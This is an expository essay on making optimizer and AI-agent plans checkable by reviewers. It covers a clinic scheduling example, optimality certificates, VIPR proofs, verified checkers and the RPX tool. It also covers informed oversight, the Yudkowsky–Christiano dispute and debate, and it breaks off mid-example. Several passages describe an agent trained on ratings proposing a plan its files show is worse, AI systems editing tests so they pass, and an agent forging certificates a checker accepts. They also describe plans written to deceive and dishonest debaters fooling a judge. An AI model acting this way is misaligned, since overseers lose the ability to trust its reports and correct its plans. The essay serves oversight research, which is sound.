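# What makes an optimizer's plan checkable by the people who must approve it

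## What a reviewer has to check in a proposed plan

An optimizer is a system that searches for the plan that scores best on a stated measure. The plan may be a staff rota, a delivery route, a budget, a bridge design or a list of steps for a robot. Some optimizers are mathematical solvers, programs that take a problem written as equations and search for the best answer. Others are automated planners, which look for a sequence of feasible actions that leads from a starting state to a goal (*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, 2026). AI agents built on language models now also draw up plans, and they sometimes write the equations that a solver uses.

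In many organizations, a reviewer has to approve a plan before anyone acts on it. The reviewer usually did not build the optimizer and cannot repeat its search. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, observe that software now routinely solves very large problems, and that solving a problem is often easier than getting people to put the solution into practice. The planner who runs the software and the workers who follow its plans may see it only as a black box. An organization can sometimes get a plan that is easier to check by accepting a lower score.

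### A clinic's weekly plan

Suppose a clinic has to decide how many routine sessions and how many complex sessions to hold in an average week. Write x for the routine sessions and y for the complex ones. Because these are averages, fractions make sense: x = 2.5 means five sessions every two weeks. The clinic values a routine session at 3 points and a complex session at 5, so it wants to make

3x + 5y

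as large as possible. This quantity is the objective. The clinic also faces constraints, conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Patients fill at most four routine sessions a week, and the specialists can staff at most six complex ones. The office has 18 hours of clerical time. A routine session, with its many short appointments, uses 3 of those hours and a complex session uses 2. In symbols:

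x ≤ 4, y ≤ 6, 3x + 2y ≤ 18,

with neither number below zero. A plan that meets all the constraints is feasible. The objective, the constraints and the data in them together make up the model. (A "language model" is something else, and always gets its full name below.)

Goerigk and Hartisch write the general problem as minimizing **c**ᵀ**x** over all **x** in 𝒳, where **x** is the list of decisions, **c** the list of costs per unit of each decision, **c**ᵀ**x** the total cost, and 𝒳 the set of feasible plans. The clinic's problem fits this form because maximizing a value is the same as minimizing its negative. A hospital's rota also fits, though its **x** might have a hundred thousand entries instead of the clinic's two.

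The optimizer proposes x = 2, y = 6. That plan uses 3·2 + 2·6 = 18 clerical hours, exactly the limit, and is worth 3·2 + 5·6 = 36 points. A short calculation can prove that no feasible plan is worth more.

But patients from complex sessions stay overnight, and the night nursing for each session costs the clinic the equivalent of 4 points. A hidden cost is a consequence that the reviewer would count against the plan, but that the model omits or the presentation obscures. The nursing is a hidden cost because the optimizer's model leaves it out. Once the clinic counts it, a complex session brings 5 − 4 = 1 point, and the clinic should maximize 3x + y. The proposed plan then brings 3·2 + 6 = 12 points. Four routine and three complex sessions also use 18 hours (3·4 + 2·3) but bring 3·4 + 3 = 15 points.

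| Plan | Clerical hours (limit 18) | Stated value, 3x + 5y | Value after nursing, 3x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 6 (proposed) | 18 | 36 | 12 |
| x = 4, y = 3 | 18 | 27 | 15 |
| x = 4, y = 6 | 24, infeasible | 42 | 18 |

The better plan scores 9 points lower on the stated objective, so more computing on the same model would not have found it. The hard part for the reviewer is noticing that the objective leaves out nursing, because a rough estimate of its effect is then enough. If nursing subtracts n points per complex session, the two feasible plans are worth 36 − 6n for the proposal and 27 − 3n for the alternative, which are equal at n = 3. A reviewer who knows only that n is more than 3 can reject the proposal.

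### Four questions about the plan

A reviewer with the clinic's proposal in hand has four things to find out:

- Is the plan feasible?
- Is it as good as claimed?
- Does the model count everything that matters?
- Will the plan that people or machines carry out match the one the reviewer approved?

Feasibility is the easiest thing to check once somebody has written down the constraints. The reviewer puts the plan's numbers into them. Four routine and six complex sessions would need 24 clerical hours, so that plan fails despite its score of 42 points. For a big rota the reviewer needs a program to do this, but the program can be simple because it does no searching. Goerigk and Hartisch point out that for the wide class of problems known as NP, a computer can check both the feasibility and the quality of a given solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power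 of the problem's size. "Quality" here means the proposed plan's score, which lets a reviewer compare it with another plan. But they add that the reviewer must already have the other plan in mind, which is unlikely in a complicated domain.

Checking that a plan is the best takes more work than checking that it is worth 36. Arithmetic is enough to confirm the plan's value, but showing that no feasible plan is worth more means ruling out infinitely many plans, and trying fifty of them by hand would not do that. Some optimizers therefore supply a certificate, extra output that lets a simple, independent program or person confirm a claim about the plan without repeating the search. *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (2026) describes solvers that return either a certificate that the solution is the best possible or an explicit bound on how far it falls short. A bound is often good enough.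 If the clinic's manager knew that no plan could be worth more than 37, they would need no further evidence that a plan worth 36 was close to the best possible value. A language model that writes a rota directly typically provides only the rota and perhaps an assurance, without a certificate or bound.

Neither check would have caught the nursing problem, because both take the model as given. *VeriSimpl* (2026), a method for checking optimization models that language models write from plain descriptions, trusts the solver to find feasible and optimal solutions but recognizes that the formulation may be wrong. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how the best value responds when the data change, is traditionally used to answer what-if questions about a model assumed to be correct. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) uses the same theory to expose faulty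 models. In the clinic, for example, raising the clerical limit from 18 hours to 20 can never lower the best achievable score, since every old plan stays feasible. If the software reported a lower score, it would contain an error.

The clinic's model would pass that test even though it omits the patients on the ward at night. *RobustOPT* (2026), a system in which people and a language model build optimization models together, has the same limit. It compares a structured version of the mathematical model with the program code, so it cannot detect an omission that the two share. The system leaves the decision maker to confirm the business facts.

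*COOPA* (2026), a set of language-model agents that formulate optimization problems, gives that person more information to check. It links each element of the model to the words in the problem description that it came from, along with a confidence score and the reasons for it. A supply chain planner could use the links to spot a misread capacity limit. An omission such as nursing would be harder to spot, because it appears in neither the description nor the model and so has no link. The developers did not measure whether the links help people verify a model faster or find more errors.

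Someone who knows the clinic has to identify what the model leaves out. A night nurse could probably do this in a minute if someone showed them what makes up the 36 points, but often nobody does. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that automated planners frequently work from a model that the user cannot see.

The manager approved averages, so whoever turns them into a rota makes decisions that the manager never saw. For example, seven complex sessions one week and five the next average six, but with two routine sessions the busier week needs 3·2 + 2·7 = 20 clerical hours, two more than a week with six complex sessions.

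Rerunning the optimizer can also open a gap between the plan that was approved and the one carried out. Goerigk and Hartisch warn that optimization software can produce completely different solutions when circumstances change, and this happens even in the clinic's two-variable problem. If the clinic valued a complex session at 2.1 points, the best plan would still be two routine and six complex sessions (18.6 points against 18.3 for four and three). At 1.9 points, four routine and three complex sessions would be better (17.7 against 17.4), halving the number of complex sessions. If the software runs every Monday on fresh figures, last week's approval gives little assurance about this week's plan. The gap can be wider still with an AI agent, since the system that proposed the steps may also revise them while carrying them out.

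Finding an error helps only if the reviewer can act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. They argue that success at catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A manager whose screen shows "36 points, optimal" and an approve button is close to that position.

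### Legible, explained and certified plans

People who want plans to be easier to check ask for three different properties, and it is easy to mistake a plan that has one for a plan that has another.

A plan is legible when its structure and presentation let a reviewer follow it and notice any errors. The clinic's plan is legible because it consists of two numbers that anyone can check against three limits. Researchers in automated planning often use the word more narrowly. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) calls a plan legible when its goal is easy to tell apart from other possible goals. A robot arm that swings wide toward the left-hand cup from the start is legible in that sense, even if the straight path would have been shorter. The broader meaning is the useful one for reviewers, because an observer can know which cup the arm is moving toward without knowing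 whether the plan contains a mistake.

*Why Not?* (2026), a paper on mission planning, requires every claim in a plan's explanation to be verifiable against the optimization model and its solution. Suppose the clinic's manager asks why the plan has no third routine session alongside the six complex ones. A faithful answer is that the nine sessions would need 3·3 + 2·6 = 21 clerical hours and the office has 18. Patients also fill only four routine sessions, but that is irrelevant here, and *Why Not?* excludes such additions by requiring that no smaller set of constraints would be enough to rule out the third session. A language model might instead answer that a third session would exhaust the staff, which sounds sensible but corresponds to nothing in the optimization model.

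Goerigk and Hartisch distinguish this kind of after-the-fact justification from what they call interpretability, where a person has an easily understood rule for working out the plan from the data. The clinic has such a rule. If a complex session is worth more than two thirds of a routine one, the clinic should hold two routine and six complex sessions; if it is worth less, four routine and three complex. A manager with that rule can change the value of a complex session from 5 points to 1 and see the recommendation change, which a justification of the finished plan does not allow.

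A certified plan comes with a certificate for a specific claim, such as that the plan is feasible or that no feasible plan is better. The clinic's problem is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints only add up fixed multiples of the decisions. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) notes that a certificate of optimality for a linear program can be checked exactly. The paper also treats a planner's proofs of optimality as needing a faithful explanation before a human operator can understand them.

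A plan can be legible, explained or proven optimal without being the other two. A handwritten rota on the ward wall is legible, but it comes with no reasons and no evidence that a better rota does not exist. A rota for 300 nurses might come with two persuasive paragraphs about its priorities, but be too tangled for anyone to follow and have no proof behind it. Or it might come with a file of numbers that a checking program accepts in a second. The head nurse then knows that the rota is optimal for the model, but not why so few nurses are working on Tuesday nights. Goerigk and Hartisch describe a similar situation, in which most of the checking tools that come with optimization are in formal mathematical language, accessible only to experts who already had high confidence in the process.

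The clinic's plan could have all three properties and still be wrong, because the model omits nursing. The certificate would prove only that 36 is the maximum of 3x + 5y, and the explanation would be faithful to that same model. Legibility offers the best chance of catching the omission, since someone who reads "six complex sessions a week" may ask who will be on the ward at night, though only experiments can show how often people do ask.

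### Who requires such checks

In its current text, *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system. It does not mention optimality or omitted costs. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The duty may not apply to an ordinary solver, because the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count search and optimisation methods among AI techniques but exclude systems that merely improve or speed up established mathematical optimisation. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with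 more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has no legal force but comes closer to calling for a checkable plan. Its companion report on AI agents includes legibility among ten principles and calls on developers to make an agent's planning logic, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning comprehensible to reviewers, rather than provide only an opaque log of its actions.

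## Mathematical certificates that a plan is valid and optimal

The clinic's optimizer proposed two routine and six complex sessions a week, worth 36 points. To confirm that no feasible plan is worth more, the manager needs only two of the constraints and some addition. The specialists can staff at most six complex sessions, so y ≤ 6 and therefore 3y ≤ 18. The clerical limit is 3x + 2y ≤ 18. Adding the two gives

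3y + (3x + 2y) ≤ 18 + 18, or 3x + 5y ≤ 36.

The left side is now the objective. Every feasible plan meets both constraints, so it is worth at most 36, and the proposed plan is worth 36.

The certificate is a list of multipliers, with 3 for the staffing limit, 1 for the clerical limit and 0 for the limit on routine sessions. The manager does not have to trust the optimizer or know how it found them. If they were wrong, the manager would see that the sum did not match the objective or that the bound was not 36. Multipliers that give a looser bound can still be useful. For example, three times x ≤ 4 plus five times y ≤ 6 gives 3x + 5y ≤ 42, which proves that the proposed plan is at most 6 points short of the best.

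### Duality, and proof that no plan exists

The clinic was not lucky to have such multipliers. Write a linear program as maximizing **c**ᵀ**x** subject to A**x** ≤ **b** and **x** ≥ 0, where each row of the matrix A, with its entry in **b**, is one constraint. Give each constraint a multiplier that is zero or more, and collect the multipliers in a list **u**. If Aᵀ**u** ≥ **c**, then every feasible plan **x** satisfies

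**c**ᵀ**x** ≤ (Aᵀ**u**)ᵀ**x** = **u**ᵀ(A**x**) ≤ **u**ᵀ**b**.

So **u**ᵀ**b** is an upper limit on what any plan can achieve. Finding the lowest such limit is itself a linear program, called the dual: minimize **b**ᵀ**u** subject to Aᵀ**u** ≥ **c** and **u** ≥ 0. The clinic's dual is to minimize 4u₁ + 6u₂ + 18u₃ subject to u₁ + 3u₃ ≥ 3 and u₂ + 2u₃ ≥ 5, and the multipliers (0, 3, 1) solve it with a value of 36. By the duality theorem, the two best values are equal whenever the original problem has an optimal plan, so every optimal plan for a linear program has a certificate of this kind.

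The certificate is also short. Basu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Helly systems and certificates in optimization*, note that a problem with n decisions needs at most n nonzero multipliers. The work of checking them grows with the square of n, and no known algorithm solves linear programs that fast.

Multipliers can also prove that no feasible plan exists. Suppose the clinic's board insists on at least four routine and at least six complex sessions. Adding three times x ≥ 4 to twice y ≥ 6 gives 3x + 2y ≥ 24, but the office's limit is 3x + 2y ≤ 18. Together they imply 0 ≤ −6, which is false. In general, suppose all the constraints, including **x** ≥ 0, are written as A**x** ≤ **b**. By Farkas' lemma, if no **x** satisfies them all, there is a list of multipliers **u** ≥ 0 with Aᵀ**u** = 0 and **b**ᵀ**u** < 0. Adding the constraints with these weights gives 0 ≤ **b**ᵀ**u**, which is impossible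 because **b**ᵀ**u** is negative. With this Farkas certificate, the manager can prove to the board that its demands are incompatible, rather than just report that the software found no plan.

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so their raw multipliers may not add up exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which lets the solver round internally but requires the certificate it exports to consist of exact fractions that a checker can add without error.

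### Why whole-number decisions are harder

Fractions made sense for the clinic's weekly averages, but most rotas need whole numbers because a nurse either works on Tuesday night or doesn't. With whole numbers, a plan's feasibility is as easy to check as before, but its optimality is harder to check.

Suppose the clinic wants a fixed timetable with whole numbers of sessions, and the office has lost an hour of clerical time, so 3x + 2y ≤ 17. The best fractional plan is x = 5/3 and y = 6, worth 35 points. The best whole-number plan is x = 1 and y = 6, worth 33. No list of multipliers can prove that 33 is the maximum, because any bound they give also applies to fractional plans, and one of those is worth 35.

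The proof has to use the fact that x and y are whole numbers, and solvers mostly do this by splitting the problem into cases. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) proposed a file format called VIPR for such proofs. A VIPR certificate is a list of statements, each of which follows from earlier ones by one of a few simple rules. A certificate for the clinic's timetable could read as follows.

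| Line | Statement | Reason | Rests on assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ≤ 1 | assumption | 1 |
| 2 | 3x + 5y ≤ 33 | 3 × line 1, plus 5 × (y ≤ 6) | 1 |
| 3 | x ≥ 2 | assumption | 3 |
| 4 | y ≤ 5.5 | ½ × (3x + 2y ≤ 17), minus 3/2 × line 3 | 3 |
| 5 | y ≤ 5 | rounding line 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3x + 5y ≤ 32 | (3x + 2y ≤ 17), plus 3 × line 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 3x + 5y ≤ 33 | unsplitting lines 2 and 6 | none |

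Line 1 is an assumption that doesn't follow from the clinic's model, so the checker records that line 2 holds only if x ≤ 1. Lines 3 to 6 deal with the other case. Line 4 is ordinary addition with multipliers. Line 5 rounds the upper limit on y down from 5.5 to 5, because y is a whole number. Without rounding, this case would give a weaker bound of 33.5. Line 7 is the step that Cheung and colleagues call unsplitting. Because x is a whole number, it is either at most 1 or at least 2, and no plan is worth more than 33 in either case, so the bound holds without any assumption. The file also contains the plan x = 1, y = 6, which the checker puts into the constraints to confirm that it is feasible and worth 33.

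This proof needed one split. A solver that splits on thirty yes-or-no decisions could face 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion. Cheung and colleagues point out that a whole-number problem may have no short certificate. The definition that Basu and colleagues use requires the checker to run in time polynomial in the combined size of the problem and the certificate, but it doesn't limit the certificate's length. A checker can therefore be simple and fast on each line while the whole certificate is far too long to check. Interactive proofs and debate, in which the checker questions whoever supplies the proof, are one proposed way around this.

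*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) certified one case of a mathematical problem about families of sets by dividing the search into 38 parts. The certificates took up 14 gigabytes, and the official VIPR checker validated them in 1,970 seconds of processor time. Earlier researchers had solved the same case in a single run without a certificate, noting that a certificate for that run would have exceeded a terabyte, too much for the checker.

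### What a proof costs to write and check

VIPR certificates became a standard option in version 10.0 of SCIP, an open-source solver. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) reports that writing and checking a certificate adds no more time than solving the problem takes.

The larger slowdown comes from the exact arithmetic that the certificates require. Hojny and colleagues ran SCIP on a standard benchmark, three times per problem with different random seeds and a two-hour limit. The exact mode solved 161 cases and the default mode 342. On cases that at least one mode solved, the exact mode was about eleven times slower on average. That gap may narrow, because the exact mode still lacks many of the default mode's techniques. It was about three times slower than a version of SCIP with those techniques switched off.

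An organization that wants a proof may have to solve a smaller problem, wait longer, or accept a plan proven only to be within a certain gap of the optimum. A VIPR file can certify a bound on the optimal value as well as an optimum.

For related problems in which every decision is yes or no, researchers log proofs in another format, which a program called VeriPB checks. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) tested a method that repeatedly calls an integer programming solver, and proof logging exposed false claims of optimality. Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, made nine such claims on four problems, and an exact version of SCIP returned four wrong results. Such errors are rare, but a user who sees only the word "optimal" cannot tell a false claim from a true one. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)*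 (2025) added logging to a solver for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible. Logging added little overhead there too, but checking took so long that it is impractical for now, according to the paper.

| Study | Extra time to write the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues, 39 easier problems | average solving time rose from 23.2 to 48.0 seconds | 11.5 seconds on average |
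| *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations* | 10.7% (median) | 5.9 times the solving time (median) |
| *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* | 19% (median) | 43 times the solving time (median) |

The last two rows show that checking a proof can take longer than finding the answer. Checking speed was not a goal in either study, and even a slow check can catch an error that a second run of the same solver could repeat.

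Some of a solver's reasoning also falls outside the certificate. Solvers simplify the problem before the main search, a step called presolving. Hojny and colleagues explain that SCIP's certificate covers only the simplified problem, because VIPR cannot yet express the simplification. SCIP lets the user check the final plan against the original constraints, but if presolving wrongly discarded a better plan, the certificate would not reveal it.

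Symmetry causes a similar difficulty. If two nurses have the same skills and contract, swapping their shifts gives an equally good rota, so a solver saves time by considering only rotas in which the first nurse works at least as many nights as the second. This rule excludes feasible plans, so it does not follow from the constraints. Van Doornmalen, Eifler and colleagues (2023) note in *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* that VIPR cannot certify it. Their proof system accepts such a rule if the certificate shows how to turn every discarded plan into a permitted one that is at least as good.

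### Who checks the checker

A checker is also a program and can contain errors. Wood, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, forged a VIPR certificate for the problem of maximizing x₁ + x₂, where each variable is 0 or 1. The maximum is 2, but the reference checker accepted a certificate giving it as 1.

The forged file misused a rule about known plans. If a clinic already has a plan worth 27 points, a certificate may use the fact that the best plan must be worth at least 27. The file reversed the inequality, treating the 27-point plan as proof that no plan could be worth more. Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to produce such a file. An AI agent rewarded for getting its plans certified is more worrying, since it might produce whatever the checker accepts.

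Formal verification closes gaps like this one. Wood and colleagues wrote a logical formula for the validity of a VIPR certificate and proved, with computer assistance, that the formula is true exactly when the certificate is valid. Their checker rejected the forgery and confirmed the 106 genuine certificates they tried. It was slower than the reference checker, taking about 104 seconds compared with 42 on the easier problems. The proof covers the formula but not the program of about 4,500 lines that translates a certificate file into it.

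Other researchers have verified the checking program itself. CakePB, a checker for yes-or-no problems, comes with a machine-checked theorem about its verdicts. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) extended it to rewritten problems, with a theorem that if CakePB accepts a proof and reports that two problems have the same optimal value, they do. A verified checker can be fast. In *PBLean* (2026), CakePB checked one test proof in under a second. PBLean itself, which turns such proofs into theorems in the proof assistant Lean so that mathematicians can build on them, took about 200 seconds. Hojny and colleagues mention that VIPR also has a formally verified checker.

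*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) holds that no proof about a real artifact is complete in itself, and uses the standard term "trusted computing base" for everything a system relies on that lies outside the proof. For a certified rota, this would include the proof assistant, the hardware, the code that reads the problem file, and the step from the proved plan to the document that the reviewer signs. If a spreadsheet export swaps two columns during that step, the proof does not apply to the rota the reviewer approves.

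### Certifying models that AI agents rewrite

AI agents now rewrite optimization models so that solvers can handle them faster, but these rewrites can introduce errors. If an agent accidentally drops a constraint, the problem may become easier to solve, and the error can be mistaken for an improvement. Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, built a checker that takes the original model, the rewritten model and a certificate. It accepts the rewrite only if the certificate proves that every feasible plan of either model can be converted into a feasible plan of the other that is no worse. The two models must then have the same optimal value.

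Their example shows why the test does not require the two models to allow exactly the same plans. A shipment of 0, 1 or 2 units has to cross two links in a row. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit delivered earns 2. The original model has a separate decision for each link, and an agent replaces them with one decision to open both for 3. Only the original model allows opening the second link and sending nothing, but that plan wastes 2 and converts into the better plan of opening nothing. Every plan in the new model converts back at the same cost. If the agent had left out the cost of the second link, the new model would contain plans that appear cheaper than any in the original, and no valid certificate could exist.

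The certificates use the same steps as VIPR (adding constraints with multipliers, rounding, and splitting into cases), plus six fixed rules for more complicated conversions. RPX uses the two models to determine which conditions the certificate must prove, so an agent cannot pass by leaving one out. The verdict does not depend on the agent's search or its explanations.

Bai and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite all 240 problems in a standard benchmark, giving it 30 minutes for each, and prepared certificates for the results. The RPX checker accepted all 240 certificates. The median check took 0.312 seconds and the longest 57.8 seconds, although the largest models had more than 27 million nonzero coefficients. RPX rejected 12,544 deliberately broken certificates, as well as all 240 genuine ones when the researchers paired them with the wrong models.

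These results show that checking is practical at a realistic scale, but not how often an agent's rewrites are correct or how often it could supply its own proof, because the researchers prepared the certificates after choosing the rewritten models. The timings exclude that preparation. Bai and colleagues add that nobody has formally verified RPX, that some correct rewrites may need rules it lacks, and that a tool for converting a solver's answer back into the original decisions has yet to be built. RPX also compares models without solving them, so a reviewer would need a separate certificate that the plan is optimal for the rewritten model.

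Other tools use a language model to help translate into formal terms, and their guarantees depend on that translation. In *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026), a language model matches the variables in one model to those in the other, and logic solvers then check the match. The system judged 149 of 150 pairs correctly, and its one mistake came from an incomplete list of correspondences. *FLARE* (2026) produces Lean proofs that cover whole families of problems, but the proofs hold for the actual models only if the formal versions are faithful to them.

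### A proved plan and a wrong model

The clinic's original certificate remains valid when overnight nursing is counted, because it concerns only the objective 3x + 5y. Including nursing changes the objective to 3x + y, which needs a different certificate. Multiplying x ≤ 4 by 3/2 and 3x + 2y ≤ 18 by 1/2, then adding the results, gives 3x + y ≤ 15, and four routine and three complex sessions achieve this bound. The manager could therefore hold valid certificates for two different plans. The choice between them depends on whether the clinic pays for the night nurses, which the arithmetic cannot settle. *RobustOPT* notes that a certificate of this kind "presupposes the model being solved".

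Like *RobustOPT*, RPX cannot detect an omission shared by both versions it compares. Bai and colleagues state that the translation from a description in ordinary language needs separate validation. *ModelEquivBench* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by comparing a model written by a language model with a trusted reference model, and it produces evidence that a third party can recheck. This comparison would catch the omission if the reference included nursing, but someone must already have thought to include it.

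A defender of certificates can reply that they free reviewers to examine the model itself. A manager who does not have to check 18 clerical hours or wonder about better plans can spend the time asking what a complex session costs. Certificates also help explain a strange plan. If the head nurse finds six complex sessions a week suspicious, a proof makes it much less likely that the cause is a bug in the optimizer or a search that stopped early. That leaves the model, the data or the nurse's own expectations.

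I find this reply convincing only under certain conditions.

The reviewer has to be able to read the model, and the certificate has to cover that same model, not a version that presolving or an agent has changed without proof. A night nurse could read the few lines of the clinic's model, but nobody can read 27 million coefficients one by one. A reviewer could still read the short list of rules that software uses to generate them, if the organization keeps such a list and shows it.

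Managers also have to spend the time saved on checking the model. A manager who thinks "proved optimal" applies to the whole plan may check it less closely than before, and so be less likely to notice the missing night nurses.

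## Arguments over whether checking is easier than planning

Certificates work for problems that somebody has written down. A clinic may want a new way of working that leaves it "running well", but it can't write down everything it means by that. The planner may also know things the reviewer doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether people can still check plans in these cases, and so far they have relied more on argument and theorems than on measurement.

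### What the planner knows

Suppose the clinic replaces its solver with an AI agent that can read the clinic's files. The manager now realizes that complex sessions need nurses overnight, but doesn't know how many points to deduct for this. The right deduction is either 0 points per complex session, if the ward has spare staff, or 4, and the manager thinks the two are equally likely. Using the average of 2, the manager scores two routine and six complex sessions at 36 − 6·2 = 24 points, and four routine and three complex at 27 − 3·2 = 21. The manager therefore prefers the first plan.

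The agent's files include the nursing contracts, which show a loss of 4 points, so the plans are really worth 12 and 15. If its developers trained the agent to propose whatever the manager rates highest, it will propose the worse plan, even though its files show that the other is better.

Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, calls this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B who rewards an agent A. U(y) is how good an action y really is by the overseer's standards, and B(y) is the reward the overseer gives. Rewarding the agent works as intended if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that nothing A knows would let it predict the overseer's mistakes. The manager's 24 points fail this test because the contracts reveal an error of 12. Arbital adds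 that the condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent; here, a smarter manager still would not know what the nurses cost.

The manager needs only the facts behind the plan, not a full account of how the agent's software works. But the agent may not be able to point to a file that contains the relevant fact, since language models also absorb information in training. And training an agent on the manager's ratings does not reward it for disclosing a fact that would lower them. The manager could reject every plan whose reasons are unclear, but would then lose some good plans.

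### Can people check a powerful plan by reading it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if an AI's plan is powerful enough to prevent an AI catastrophe, people can't make it safe to use by checking it first. He thinks somebody will have to use a powerful AI for a "pivotal" act, one large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People can't carry out such an act today, he reasons, so the plan must rely on things the AI has worked out and people have not. People can predict a plan's consequences only from what they know, so reading it won't tell them whether the consequences are good. He adds that the AI might write the plan to deceive them.

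He compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century looking at the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, they would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they have never heard of.

They could, however, switch the machine on. An hour's trial would show that it cools a room, even if no one understood why. But trying out a machine or a plan can miss harm that appears elsewhere or later. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants for about four decades before chemists worked out in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.

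Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim that people couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because, he says, verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. He gives no examples and says he states most of his disagreements without argument.

Other items on Christiano's list supply some of the missing premises. He doubts that any single act has to be pivotal, since AI systems could lower the risk through many contributions, such as advancing safety research. He expects them to become useful for this before they become catastrophically dangerous. He also expects early systems to handle big projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks that gave quick feedback. If he is right, reviewers would mostly see modest proposals they could test one at a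 time.

Christiano concedes that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were already running. He also thinks that probably no reward anyone could build would be safe for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize as hard as it can.

The two men therefore mostly have different kinds of plan in mind. Christiano's claim fits a rota that the clinic can try for a month, a drug that must pass trials, or a program that comes with tests. Yudkowsky's fits a plan that works by an unfamiliar mechanism and that nobody can try on a small scale or undo. Some plans drawn up by people share part of that difficulty. For example, a health service that permanently closes a hospital may not learn the full effects for years.

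Recent experience with AI supports both sides. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, credit much of AI's progress to training on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs and code with tests. They also report that when the training setup is even slightly wrong, AI systems often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. In human research and development, engineers don't usually try a million designs and keep the one their colleagues rate highest. An optimizer that does this with a manager's ratings will tend to find plans whose faults the manager overlooks.

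### Questioning the planner

A reviewer who can't check a whole plan may still be able to check the planner's answers to well-chosen questions. Computer scientists study this idea as interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts it to a fallible person questioning a language model.

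In one example, an organizer checks a language model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists all J requirements, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the language model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each round detects it with probability at least 1/J, however the language model answers. A faulty schedule therefore passes all m rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/J)ᵐ.

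With 100 requirements and one conflict, the organizer would need 299 draws to push that probability below 5%, which is more work than going through the list once. If a quarter of the requirements failed, 11 draws would do. Random questions save work when a fault shows up in many places, and some tests are designed so that even a single fault does. Zhang and colleagues mention a classic check of matrix multiplication, in which one wrong entry makes a random test fail at least half the time.

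Their theorems also cover an organizer who sometimes makes mistakes but carries out each check correctly at least 99% of the time. Eleven draws still keep the chance of accepting a schedule with a quarter of its requirements broken below 5%. But the theorems then guarantee a sound schedule only about a 90% chance of passing, even if the language model answers every question properly, because each extra check is another chance to reject it by mistake. The questions come from the organizer's list, so a requirement that nobody thought of is never checked.

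Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a second AI system to look for faults in the first one's work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. One AI writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes a step that calls a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the deployed program uses a different version of the library. A human judge can settle that point in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

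If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument goes six levels deep, it ends in a million simple claims, but the judge of a debate examines only one. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the 2018 theorem as showing that optimal debaters let a judge with polynomial time answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The theorem assumes that the honest debater can always work out which of the opponent's claims is false.

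### Flaws that nobody can locate

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with the example of a number several hundred digits long that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors.

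Alice, a dishonest debater, says that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob, her opponent, has run the fast test, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. Neither of them can tell which. If he picks a range at random, her claim about it is probably true and he loses. Even if he picks a range that contains a factor, she splits it into ten again.

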